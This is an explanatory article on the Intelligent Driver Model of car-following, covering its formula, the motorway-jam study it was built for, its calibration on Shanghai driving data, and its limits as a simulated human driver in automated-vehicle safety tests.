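# The Intelligent Driver Model as a stand-in for human drivers in the safety testing of automated vehicles

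## Simulated human drivers in the safety testing of automated vehicles

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a short formula that computes how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published it in 2000 to reproduce motorway traffic jams. Engineers now also use it to simulate human drivers in tests of automated vehicles. An automated vehicle has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that do the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Whether the IDM is good enough for these tests depends on what the simulated driver has to do, which differs a good deal from test to test.

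### Why developers and regulators test in simulation

Serious crashes are so rare per kilometre that measuring their frequency in road tests would require an enormous amount of driving. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 calculation by Wachenfeld and Winner, based on German statistics on fatal accidents. To show at the 5% significance level that an automated vehicle is about twice as good as human drivers, a developer would have to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 100,000 kilometres a year, would need 66 years to drive that far. The distance would be even longer if the comparison left out careless drivers, because the remaining drivers crash less often.

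Road testing also endangers other road users. Testers cannot make a lorry brake violently in front of unsuspecting motorists to see how an automated car copes. Waiting for such events to happen is hardly better. In *Modeling Automated Driving in Microscopic Traffic Simulations for Traffic Performance Evaluations*, Farah, Postigo and colleagues (2022) call it "reactive and unethical" to study the effects of automated vehicles only after they have filled the roads.

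In a simulation, an engineer can stage a braking lorry ten thousand times, varying its speed, its distance and the state of the road one at a time. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (Geller, Becker et al., 2026) describes simulation as often the first stage of testing, after which developers repeat selected cases with real vehicles. Regulators also accept evidence from simulation. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must prove their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

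The credibility criteria matter because, as Farah and colleagues write, simulation results are "only as good as the mathematical models involved". These include models of people as well as of tyres and sensors.

### What a car-following model does

A car-following model is a rule for how a driver adjusts speed behind another vehicle in the same lane. A simulator needs additional rules for steering and changing lanes.

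*Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) lists the IDM's three inputs: the distance from the vehicle's front bumper to the vehicle ahead, the vehicle's own speed, and the difference between the two speeds. The output is the vehicle's acceleration, which is negative when the driver brakes. The simulator calculates this acceleration, moves the vehicle accordingly for a fraction of a second, and repeats. Six settings describe the driver and the car, including the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, the distance the driver likes to keep, and how hard the driver is comfortable braking.

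The IDM always produces the same acceleration for the same settings and situation, and it has no term for attention. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists reaction time, errors in judging distance and speed, and the habit of watching several vehicles ahead among the human factors that the model omits.

A review by Zhou and colleagues found that the original IDM article had 3,458 citations by May 2025, more than for any other classic car-following model. The Optimal Velocity Model of 1995 came second with 2,628. The review also lists about a dozen studies of road junctions that use the IDM for background or human-driven vehicles. SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, includes the IDM, and in 2026 Geller and colleagues still called the model "commonly used".

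The IDM is the most cited model of its kind and a standard choice in research, but neither its citations nor the surveys of simulation practice establish that most safety tests rely on it. Farah and colleagues examined how researchers simulate automated vehicles and deliberately left out the modelling of human driving. In *Evolution of Traffic Microsimulation and Its Use for Modeling Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Raju and Farah (2021) found that researchers who simulated automated vehicles with a simulator's built-in models mostly chose VISSIM, a commercial program. VISSIM uses a different, psychophysical car-following model, in which drivers respond to a change only once it is large enough to notice.

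### Measuring and fitting a pair of cars

The gap between two cars is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. The time gap, which some sources call time headway, is the gap divided by the follower's speed. It is the time the follower needs, at its current speed, to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now. For example, a car driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road with a gap of 30 metres has a time gap of 1.5 seconds.

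Time to collision is the same gap divided by the closing speed. If the leader slows to 15 metres per second while the follower stays at 20, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the cars will collide in 6 seconds if neither changes speed. If both drive at 20, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is undefined, however small the gap.

A situation can therefore look dangerous by one measure and safe by the other. A driver 10 metres behind another car, with both travelling at 20 metres per second, has a time gap of only half a second, but the time to collision is undefined because the gap isn't closing. A driver approaching a stationary queue 60 metres away at the same speed has a time gap of 3 seconds, which would be generous in moving traffic. The time to collision is also 3 seconds, which is urgent, since drivers in towns start braking at a time to collision of 3 to 4 seconds,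 according to a study cited by Wang and colleagues.

To calibrate the IDM from a recording of one car following another, a researcher puts a simulated follower behind the recorded leader and adjusts the settings until the simulated gap matches the recorded one as closely as possible. Zhou and colleagues relay advice from Treiber and Arne Kesting that fitting the gap is more reliable than fitting speed or acceleration, that one measurement a second is enough, and that the recording should last at least 300 seconds. Zhou and colleagues also report that several settings jointly determine what the simulated driver does in any one state of traffic. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that each setting on its own describes something true of the driver.

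Validation means testing the calibrated model on driving not used to calibrate it. With ten minutes of recording, one could fit the settings on the first five and compare simulated and recorded gaps on the last five. Passing this test shows that the model can predict this driver in this sort of traffic. But if the leader never braked hard in those ten minutes, even perfect agreement would not show whether the model can predict the driver's response in an emergency.

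### Three jobs for a simulated human

A simulated human driver can control the surrounding vehicles, serve as the human baseline in a comparison, or act as a reference driver whose performance sets the pass mark.

Surrounding traffic means the simulated vehicles that share the road with the vehicle under test. Engineers prefer closed-loop simulation, in which the tested vehicle's actions change what happens next, because replayed recordings of real cars cannot react. If the vehicle under test brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the replayed car behind drives through it. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a closed-loop simulator in which the IDM sets the speed of every car, lorry, bus and motorcycle. At each time step, the simulator recomputes the other vehicles' actions in response to the path that the automated vehicle has actually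 driven. Its developers used it to produce training data for an automated Lexus, but surrounding traffic serves the same purpose in a test.

Simulated drivers in safety tests need to react plausibly and behave in varied ways. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes the IDM and a common lane-changing model as "overly accommodating" and lacking the diversity of human driving. For example, an automated car could force its way into a gap that is too small, and the test would record a successful merge because the simulated driver behind braked. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) likewise finds that rule-based driver models struggle with complex interactions, and points to models that learn from recorded traffic instead.

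Other work supports the criticism in these two papers, which readers might otherwise discount because both are about newer ways of generating traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, also concludes that such models capture important features of aggregate traffic but struggle to reproduce the differences between individual drivers. Zhou and colleagues, who admire the IDM, acknowledge this weakness too. However, the IDM needs little computing power. Wang and colleagues consider simple non-linear models better when a developer has to simulate very large distances, and learned models better when accuracy matters more.

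A human baseline is the human driving with which an automated vehicle is compared. In a study described by Farah and colleagues, Bose and Ioannou simulated cars with adaptive cruise control (a driver-assistance system that keeps a set speed or a set gap) alongside cars that represented ordinary drivers and followed the Gipps model, an older car-following rule. Any error in the human baseline affects the result. If the simulated drivers are clumsier than real people, the automated system will look better than it should. Farah and colleagues point out that researchers infer the benefits of automation from such comparisons, and that most current traffic simulations contain no collisions. If the simulated humans never crash, a study that uses them cannot show that automation reduces crash rates.

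A reference driver is a modelled driver whose performance in a scenario sets the pass mark for an automated driving system. In the procedure Wang and colleagues describe, engineers first collect the reasonably foreseeable versions of a scenario, such as all the distances and speeds at which another car might cut in. They run the reference driver through these versions and mark the ones in which it crashes. Then they run the automated vehicle through the same set, and it should avoid every collision that the reference driver avoids. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, uses reference drivers in this way.

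A simulated driver that sets the pass mark for an automated vehicle should be fixed, easy to explain and based on how people respond in emergencies. Variety is of little use in this role, though simulated surrounding traffic badly needs it. Wang and colleagues judge car-following models, including the IDM, "inappropriate" as references because they describe ordinary driving, not how a driver reacts to imminent danger. The test results they cite are for the Gipps model and another early rule, so their case against the IDM rests on what it was built to describe rather than on a measured failure. Their presumption still seems reasonable, because a model's fit to ordinary driving can reveal little about emergencies.

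Zhou and colleagues write that the IDM is designed to keep a follower from hitting the leader as long as the brakes can deliver the deceleration needed. This is useful in the control software of a driver-assistance system, and harmless or even convenient in a study of traffic jams, where a collision would spoil the simulation. For the same reason, the review calls the IDM "not suitable for evaluating driving safety".

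*Simulation to Scaled City* is more cautious. Its simulations add a separate safe-following rule to the IDM, on the grounds that car-following models are not inherently collision-free. Zhou and colleagues also attach a condition about braking limits to their guarantee, so the two positions are closer than they appear. Any collision that still occurred would result from the physics of the situation or the simulator's arithmetic, not from driver inattention.

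### Which human driver?

Calling an automated vehicle "better than a human driver" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between these meanings without saying so.

One benchmark is the average driver, a statistic that includes all lapses. Wang and colleagues note that the international standard ISO 21448 expresses the target as accidents per kilometre, while a 2022 European Union regulation uses accidents per hour. Such a rate covers everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers.

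Another is the attentive driver, who is sober and looking at the danger when it arises. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, calls its model of this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

The draft UN regulation, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), requires a system to perform at least at the level of a "competent and careful human driver". Wang and colleagues take "careful" to mean recognising a risk in time, and "competent" to mean then handling it well. They add that a driver can be too careful to serve as a standard, because a vehicle held to that standard would drive too cautiously to make progress.

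Human drivers can differ widely in how they handle the same situation. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, when the leader brakes hard to a stop. If the follower brakes equally hard but starts one second later, it travels an extra 20 metres and stops 10 metres behind the leader. This is roughly what one would expect of an attentive driver. A follower who glances at a phone and starts braking two seconds late travels an extra 40 metres and hits the leader. The average driver is a mixture of these two, but mostly the attentive one. A careful driver might have seen the trouble further up the road, or might have left a gap of more than 30 metres.

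An automated vehicle could therefore have fewer crashes than the average driver over a billion kilometres and still hit the vehicle ahead in cases where an attentive person would have stopped.

The IDM does not match any of these drivers well. It has none of the lapses in attention that partly determine how the average driver performs. It starts to respond the moment the vehicle ahead slows, which even an attentive person cannot do. Researchers also usually fit it to ordinary traffic, whereas Wang and colleagues want a competent driver to be modelled on skilled people in emergencies.

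## How the model works and the motorway jams it was built to reproduce

A driver on a motorway wants to reach a preferred speed without hitting the car ahead. The IDM combines both aims in one formula for acceleration. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) gave the formula in the form below, except for the "max", which was added later.

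acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s∗/s)²]

s∗ = s₀ + max(0, vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab)))

Three variables describe the situation on the road. They are the follower's speed (v), the gap (s), and the follower's speed minus the leader's (Δv), which is positive when the gap is closing. The other letters are settings for the desired speed (v₀), the desired time gap (T), the gap the driver keeps in a standing queue (s₀), the maximum acceleration (a), and the deceleration the driver finds comfortable (b). The exponent 4 is also a setting, though users of the model rarely change it.

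On an empty road s is very large, so the last term in the brackets is negligible and the car pulls away from standstill with acceleration a. As the car speeds up, the term (v/v₀)⁴ reduces the acceleration, but only slightly at first because of the fourth power. At half the desired speed the car still has 94% of its initial acceleration, and at the desired speed it has none.

The last term compares s∗, the gap the driver would like, with the actual gap. If the actual gap is half the desired one, the term equals 4 and the car brakes. The desired gap is the sum of a fixed part s₀, a part vT that grows with speed, and a part v·Δv/(2√(ab)) that grows with the closing speed. A driver who is catching up with the car ahead therefore wants more room than one who is matching its speed.

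*Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a textbook chapter by Treiber and Kesting, includes the "max" in the formula for the desired gap to handle a leader that is pulling away. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. The closing speed is −10 m/s, and without the "max" the desired gap would be −57 metres. The model squares this value, which removes the minus sign, so the follower would brake at 5.2 m/s² even though the leader is pulling away. With the "max", the follower accelerates gently.

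### The settings

Each setting has a plain meaning, which is a large part of the model's appeal. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, use the settings to describe types of driver. An aggressive driver has a time gap of 1.0 second and a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s², while a timid driver has 1.8 seconds and 1 m/s². The values for an ordinary car on a motorway vary a good deal between publications, even though the same few people wrote most of those publications. The last column below comes from *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, the explanatory page of an online traffic simulation.

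| Setting | Treiber and colleagues, 2000 | Kesting and colleagues, "normal" driver | Treiber and Kesting, motorway | Online simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ | 120 km/h | 120 km/h | 120 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Desired time gap T | 1.6 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Standstill gap s₀ | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Maximum acceleration a | 0.73 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration b | 1.67 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

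The largest disagreement is over a, the maximum acceleration. The online simulation uses a value that its documentation describes as very low, to encourage stop-and-go traffic. The documentation gives 0.8 to 2.5 m/s² as the realistic range. The value Treiber and colleagues used in 2000 is just below that range, and a car accelerating with it needs 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h. They acknowledge that an average car can do this in 10 to 20 seconds, but argue that their value is typical of everyday driving.

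### A worked example

With the settings from 2000, a modelled car following another at a steady 30 metres per second (108 km/h) settles at a gap of 85 metres, or 2.8 seconds. The 2-metre minimum gap and 1.6-second time gap in those settings would give only 2 + 30 × 1.6 = 50 metres.

The extra distance comes from the desired speed. At 30 metres per second the car is already at 90% of v₀, so (v/v₀)⁴ is 0.66 and only 0.34 of the maximum acceleration remains. In steady driving the gap term has to cancel that remainder. At a gap of 50 metres the gap term would be larger than the remainder, and the car would slow down. The steady gap is (s₀ + vT) divided by the square root of 1 − (v/v₀)⁴. At 20 metres per second this gives 36 metres, or 1.8 seconds. At 33 metres per second, just below the desired speed, it gives 276 metres.

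So the simulated car drives at a longer time gap than T, at least on a fast road. If someone sets T to 1.6 seconds and then tests whether an automated vehicle can merge into the traffic, the vehicle has much more room than a 1.6-second gap would give it.

If the leader is travelling at 20 m/s while the follower is still doing 30, the closing speed is 10 m/s, the last part of the desired gap adds 136 metres, and s∗ rises to 186 metres. The follower brakes firmly, at 3.2 m/s², if the real gap is 85 metres, and at 9.8 m/s² if it is 50 metres. The second figure equals the acceleration due to gravity, and tyres can manage it only with a friction coefficient of about 1, on a good dry road.

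The model brakes nearly ten times as hard as necessary. If the leader is 50 metres ahead and holds its speed, the time to collision is 5 seconds, and a constant deceleration of 1.0 m/s² is enough to avoid contact.

A simulated driver approaching the slower car from far behind would start slowing much earlier and avoid this position, but a slower car can create it instantly by changing lanes. Zhou and colleagues list exaggerated braking at high speeds and during lane changes among the model's known faults. This braking is likely to appear when the IDM is used to simulate the car behind an automated vehicle that cuts in.

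### Why the model avoids collisions

The reason for the strong braking is easiest to see when the obstacle stands still, such as the end of a queue. The closing speed then equals the follower's own speed. If the approach is fast, the closing-speed part of the desired gap outweighs the others, and one can ignore the rest of the formula for a moment. What remains is:

braking ≈ a · (v² / (2s√(ab)))² = (v²/2s)² / b

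The required deceleration, r = v²/2s, is the constant deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle. The model brakes the car at r²/b, which is r multiplied by r/b.

If r is smaller than the comfortable deceleration b, the car brakes less than it needs to, and leaves some of the work for later. If r is larger than b, the car brakes more than it needs to. At 30 metres per second and 400 metres from the obstacle, r is 1.1 m/s² and the braking is about 0.8. At 150 metres, r is 3.0 and the braking is 5.4. At 100 metres, r is 4.5 and the braking is 12.1, which no ordinary car can deliver. (The full formula gives 0.7, 6.5 and 15.0.)

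The required deceleration changes as the car slows and the distance shrinks. Differentiating v²/2s, with the braking rule above, gives the equation that Treiber and Kesting use to explain the model's behaviour:

dr/dt = (v·r / (s·b)) · (b − r)

The right-hand side is negative when r is above b and positive when r is below b, so r moves towards b, the value at which comfortable braking is just enough. If the situation requires more than comfortable braking, the driver brakes harder than necessary until comfortable braking is enough again.

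The correction depends on the square in the gap term. Treiber and colleagues point out that it disappears with an exponent of 1 or less. At 1, the car would brake at r with no margin, and below 1 it would brake too little when r exceeds b.

Real brakes limit how hard the car can slow down, but this matters less than the figure of 12.1 might suggest. Suppose the car can brake at no more than 9 m/s². From 100 metres it needs only half of that, so it stops in time. It hits the obstacle only if r is above 9, which at this speed means that the obstacle appears less than 50 metres ahead, too close for any driver to stop the car.

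### What the argument assumes

This argument works only because the simulated driver, unlike a human, never reacts slowly, misjudges distances or speeds, or stops paying attention. The simulated driver also responds only to the vehicle directly ahead and cannot steer. The formula therefore cannot represent a driver swerving onto the hard shoulder or noticing a car in the next lane begin to drift across.

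Instant reaction matters most near the limit of braking. For the obstacle at 100 metres, a one-second delay in braking would raise the required deceleration from 4.5 to 6.4 m/s². Two seconds of inattention would raise it to 11.3 m/s², making a crash certain.

Responding only to the car in front, by contrast, makes the model less capable than human drivers. In dense traffic on German motorways the most common time gaps are 0.9 to 1 second, about the same as a typical reaction time, and some drivers follow at 0.3 seconds. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, note that this last gap is two or three times too short for even a very attentive driver who watches only the car in front. They infer that people also look further ahead, for example at the brake lights of the next few cars.

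The IDM reacts faster than a person but responds to less of the road ahead. In both respects it resembles adaptive cruise control, as its developers have repeatedly said. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* notes that models of this kind may describe such systems better than they describe the human drivers they were meant for, because the controller's response time, like the model's, is negligible.

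### Why some simulators still add a rule against collisions

*Simulation to Scaled City* adds a safe-following rule to the IDM that forbids any speed at which the follower might crash if its leader suddenly braked as hard as possible. Rare crashes still occurred where vehicles merged.

This is partly because the argument above concerns a car that approaches an obstacle smoothly. Lane changes and slip roads can put vehicles into positions that no smooth approach would produce. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) examined what the original equations do from such starting points, and the results are sometimes absurd. If a car with a standstill gap of 2 metres is stationary 1.5 metres behind another, the formula with the settings from 2000 gives an acceleration of −0.57 m/s², and the car reverses to restore the missing half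 metre. In another example, with unusual settings, the backward speed grows without limit in a finite time.

Programmers have long handled this by overriding the formula. The online simulation, for example, sets the speed to zero whenever the next step would make it negative, because real drivers just wait. But Albeaik and colleagues object that once a program clips values this way, its output may no longer be a solution of any version of the model, and properties proved for the equations may not carry over. This objection also applies to the absence of collisions.

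Time steps also cause trouble, because the equations describe continuous adjustment while a simulator recalculates at intervals. *Car-Following-Models*, part of the documentation for the SUMO simulator, gives the default interval as one second, during which a car at motorway speed travels 30 metres. According to the documentation, a desired time gap shorter than the driver's reaction interval can lead to very hard braking or collisions. SUMO also caps emergency braking, at 9 m/s² for cars by default.

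Collision counts from such a program can include cases where nothing touched. SUMO's *Safety* explains that, by default, the simulator registers a collision when the gap falls below the vehicle's minimum gap, normally 2.5 metres. It then moves the following vehicle to the next stretch of its route and continues the simulation. This is a reasonable way to catch programming faults in a study of traffic flow, but it is useless as a picture of an accident. Kesting and colleagues say much the same of simulated crashes in general, arguing that they result from unstable models or from kinematics and have no "explanatory or predictive power".

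### The German motorway study

None of this mattered for the original study, which was about congestion. Treiber and colleagues wanted to know why traffic breaks down in different ways at different places, and whether a model of individual cars could reproduce the differences. An earlier theory, which treated traffic as a kind of fluid, had predicted several types of jam, with the type depending mainly on how much traffic arrives and how severely the bottleneck restricts it.

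The data came from detectors in the road surface on the A5 near Frankfurt, the A9 near Munich and the A8 from Munich towards Salzburg. The detectors registered passing vehicles and their speeds, and the researchers used one-minute averages. They looked at about 100 traffic breakdowns and chose representative ones to simulate.

The types of congestion differ in where the jam is and whether it pulsates. A small jam can stay at a bottleneck or travel backwards along the road. A longer jam can be slow traffic at a nearly even speed, slow traffic with regular oscillations, or separate stop-and-go waves with free-flowing traffic between them. Treiber and colleagues found all of these on real motorways, though they took the clearest cases of long, even congestion from Dutch data.

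The researchers simulated motorway sections up to 13 kilometres long, with a single lane of identical five-metre cars and no overtaking. Measurements at the upstream end determined how many cars entered and how fast. At the downstream end, cars usually left freely, but in one case the researchers imposed the measured speeds there as well. They did not feed in readings from the detectors in between, which numbered up to eight, so a jam in the middle had to arise from the model.

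A single-lane model has no slip roads and cannot represent a lane closed by roadworks, so the researchers represented every bottleneck by changing T, the time gap drivers keep. Where drivers keep a longer gap, fewer cars per hour get through, and this affects traffic upstream much as a closed lane or a hill would. All other settings stayed the same.

On 6 August 1998 an incident on the A5 appears to have closed the right-hand lane for 70 minutes. To simulate it, the researchers raised the drivers' desired time gap, T, at that spot from 1.6 to 5 seconds, then let it fall to 2.8 before the lane reopened. A simulated jam formed at once, with its front fixed at the incident and its tail growing backwards. When the lane reopened, the front began to move upstream at 15 km/h, as it had on the real road. However, the simulated oscillations near the tail came about every 3 minutes, rather than about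 every 8 as on the real road.

The A9 needed more adjustment, because the simulation produced no jam with the standard settings and the measured traffic. The researchers concluded that this road carried less traffic per lane than the A5, and raised T to 2.2 seconds along the approach and 2.5 seconds at the bottleneck. The simulation then produced a jam that oscillated every 8 to 10 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes in the data.

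The most impressive case is the A8, where a hill and a lane closure produced two overlapping jams on the evening of 2 November 1998. The researchers raised T to 1.9 seconds on the hill and took the effects of the lane closure from the speeds measured at the downstream end. Traffic flowed freely at both ends of the section until 17:50, but the simulation still produced the jam that had formed between them.

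In the fourth case, on the A5 northbound, the researchers "could not obtain satisfactory simulation results" when they used real traffic flows at the boundaries and adjusted only T. After switching to a constant inflow and starting the jams by hand, they could show that a pinned jam and a moving one can pass through each other without either dissolving.

The agreement is qualitative throughout, as the researchers acknowledge. They had also used the same jams to set up the model. On the A5 they chose T so that the outflow roughly matched readings from a detector near the incident, and on the A9 they raised T after their first attempt failed. This is closer to calibration than to validation. Still, adjusting one number per site leaves very little freedom to reproduce where a jam starts, which way its ends move and whether it oscillates. *Empirical Features of Congested Traffic States and Their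 Implications for Traffic Modeling*, a later study of the A5 by Schönhof and Helbing, supports the classification. Among about 245 breakdowns over 165 days in 2001, they again identified five patterns and their combinations.

### How a small disturbance grows into a stop-and-go wave

Suppose a driver in a dense line of traffic slows briefly from 20 to 18 metres per second. The driver behind takes a little while to match that speed and gets too close, then has to drop below 18 for a time to restore the gap. The next driver therefore has to slow down even more, and the slowdown grows from car to car until someone far enough back stops.

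In real traffic, reaction time might account for some of the delay. The IDM has no reaction time, so its delay has to come from drivers adjusting their speed slowly. The setting a controls how slowly they adjust, because it scales both gentle acceleration and gentle braking. The ratio v₀/a is a rough measure of how long a car takes to adapt its speed, and with the values from 2000 it is 46 seconds. Treiber and colleagues found that traffic becomes less stable when a or T is smaller, or when b is larger. Zhou and colleagues write that a larger b makes traffic more stable, but the formula supports the original finding. Because b is in the denominator of the closing-speed term, a larger b weakens the driver's early response to a slower car.

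Whether a disturbance grows also depends on traffic density. In sparse traffic, each driver has room to absorb it. At intermediate densities, small disturbances fade and large ones grow, so the same road with the same traffic may flow or jam depending on whether a large disturbance has just occurred. At higher densities, even a slight disturbance is enough to cause a jam.

Once a wave has formed, it moves backwards because cars leave at the front while others join at the rear. A stationary car takes up about 7 metres, including the gap to the next car, and cars pull away roughly 1.6 seconds apart. The front of the jam therefore moves back 7 metres every 1.6 seconds, or about 16 km/h. The waves measured on the German motorways moved at about 15 km/h, as did the simulated ones.

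Schönhof and Helbing report that researchers disagree about how real waves begin. Some believe that jams can appear without any evident cause, while others, such as Carlos Daganzo, trace them to a lane change in front of tightly packed cars. A model with one lane can show how such a disturbance grows, but not where it came from.

The waves are also sensitive to the acceleration setting, a. Zhou and colleagues show that traffic that has almost stopped is stable when a ≥ s₀/T². With the settings from 2000, the right-hand side is 0.78 m/s² and a is 0.73 m/s², so the traffic is narrowly unstable. They add that when a is above 1.5 m/s², the model produces no waves under nearly all plausible combinations of the other settings. That rules out much of the range of accelerations labelled realistic in the online simulation. A researcher who wants jams will therefore tend to choose a low value, whether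 or not real drivers accelerate that gently.

The IDM also fails to match how speed fluctuations grow along a column of real cars. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Jiang and others in which the fluctuations grew quickly over the first few cars and more slowly further back, whereas in the IDM they start small and grow faster and faster. A later analysis of a 25-car experiment attributed the real pattern to drivers' random variations in speed, which the original formula does not include, and found that reaction delay had little effect.

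### Jams as evidence about drivers

Treiber and colleagues ran the same situations through a fluid-type model, which contains no individual drivers, and it reproduced the observations too. They rightly concluded that neither lane changes nor differences between drivers are needed to explain the basic patterns, since both identical cars in a single lane and a fluid produce the observed jams. This finding about traffic supports the theory that the amount of traffic and the strength of the bottleneck largely determine what kind of jam develops.

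But if a jam depends little on the details of driving, reproducing it is weak evidence that a model has those details right. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing later gave the simulated drivers reaction times and errors of judgement, and let them look several cars ahead. The effects of these changes largely cancelled out, and the same kinds of jam appeared, although with longer waves. Drivers who react instantly and drivers who react late can therefore produce similar congestion, even though they would not be equally able to avoid a lorry that stopped in front of them.

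The A5 data were one-minute averages, so they could not show how individual drivers behaved. When the motorway was carrying 1,600 vehicles an hour in each of its three lanes, each average covered about 80 vehicles. If one of those drivers had looked up late and braked at 7 m/s², the average would hardly have changed. The original paper also shows how a single simulated car accelerates and brakes, and the curves look plausible, but it does not compare them with a recording of any particular driver.

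## How closely the model follows individual drivers in Shanghai

Testing whether the IDM reproduces a particular person's driving requires recordings of that person and of the car ahead. The strongest evidence in the model's favour comes from Shanghai. Between 2012 and 2015, Tongji University, General Motors and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 60 drivers use five cars equipped with radar and cameras. The cars recorded 161,055 km of everyday trips, so researchers call the study naturalistic.

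Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai*, searched the recordings for periods in which a driver stayed within 120 metres of the same car ahead for more than 15 seconds. They kept the 42 drivers who accounted for nearly all of the car-following on urban expressways and picked 50 periods at random for each. The 2,100 periods total 863 minutes, averaging about 25 seconds each. None contains a collision, so the test covers ordinary driving.

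### How the calibration works

Calibrating the model for one driver takes four steps:

1. Place a simulated follower at the recorded gap behind the leader, at the recorded speed.
2. Move the leader exactly as it moved on the road. Every tenth of a second, calculate the follower's acceleration from the formula and update its speed and position.
3. Compare the simulated gap with the recorded gap throughout the period.
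4. Change the settings and repeat, until the error stops shrinking.

Researchers prefer to fit the gap rather than the speed because small speed errors can add up to a large error in the gap. A simulated car that drives half a metre per second too fast for 20 seconds ends up 10 metres too close to the car ahead. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, point out that fitting the gap also reduces the average speed error.

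Zhu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for the search. It starts with 300 sets of settings and scores each one. It then carries the best sets forward and creates new ones by combining pairs and making random changes, repeating the process for up to 300 generations. A set that makes the simulated car crash receives a large penalty. They ran the search 12 times for each driver and kept the best result.

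Their error measure was:

error = √[ Σ(simulated gap − recorded gap)² / Σ(recorded gap)² ]

If the real gap is always 20 metres and the simulated gap is always 4 metres off, the error is 20%. A 4-metre difference adds the same amount to the sum whether the real gap is 5 metres or 50, although at 5 metres it could determine whether the car hits the one ahead. Kesting and Treiber also tried a measure that divides each difference by the gap at that moment, which gives short gaps more weight.

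Before using real data, Zhu and colleagues tested the search on artificial recordings. They generated these with the Gazis-Herman-Rothery model, a rule from around 1960, and set all four of its parameters to 1. The search reproduced the gaps with an error of 0.3%, but it returned 1.19 for one parameter and 0.90 for another, so a nearly perfect fit does not guarantee correct parameters.

To validate the model, the researchers divided each driver's 50 periods into five groups. They fitted the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been used for testing.

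### Five models compared

The IDM's error was 19% in both fitting and testing. Across the five models, errors ranged from 19% to 25% in fitting and 19% to 34% in testing. *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which used 20 drivers from the same Shanghai project, gives an average gap of 17.5 metres and speed of 10 metres per second. At that gap, a 19% error is 3.3 metres, which a car at that speed covers in a third of a second.

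Zhu and colleagues judged the IDM suitable for simulating Shanghai traffic because it had the lowest test error, varied least from driver to driver and never crashed. They also preferred it to the Wiedemann 99 model, which the VISSIM simulator uses, because the IDM has about half as many settings and is easier to calibrate.

An earlier study makes this ranking less certain. *Calibrating Car-following Models For Chinese Drivers Using Naturalistic Driving Data* (Zhu, Wang and Tarko, 2017) compared the same five models on 2,100 periods from the same project, and the IDM came last. The table gives the models' errors in the 2017 study beside the number of simulated collisions in the 2018 tests.

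| Model | Fitting error, 2017 | Test error, 2017 | Collisions in testing, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazis-Herman-Rothery | 16.6% | 28.3% | 40 |
| Gipps | 16.6% | 30.5% | 0 |
| IDM | 14.1% | 47.0% | 0 |
| Full velocity difference | 14.3% | 20.1% | 50 |
| Wiedemann | 13.0% | 29.2% | 4 |

The full velocity difference model ranked first in 2017. In this model, drivers adjust their speed towards an ideal for their gap to the vehicle ahead, and also respond to the difference in speed between the two vehicles. It ranked first again, with a test error of 21%, in *Calibrating and Validating Car-Following Models on Urban Expressways for Chinese Drivers*, a journal article on the Shanghai data.

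The 2017 analysis left out gaps below 7 metres, speeds below 18 km/h and speed differences above 2.5 metres per second. The 2018 study dropped these limits and so included cars coming to a stop. The full velocity difference model produced collisions with the car ahead during these stops, and the collisions probably account for much of its higher error.

The wider selection may also have helped the IDM, because steady following barely constrains some of its settings. When Kesting and Treiber fitted the model to recordings of three drivers in Stuttgart, the search gave two of them a desired speed of about 250 km/h, the highest value allowed. Neither driver had a clear road at any point in the recordings, so any high value fitted equally well. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) accordingly lists completeness of the data among the crucial conditions for a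 good calibration.

So the IDM ranks first in Shanghai only when stop-and-go driving is included. Including it seems right for anyone simulating city traffic. He and Wang (2023), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models on Urban Streets Using Naturalistic Driving Data*, later found that the IDM was also the best model for Shanghai's ordinary streets, though with larger errors of 24% in fitting and 28% in testing.

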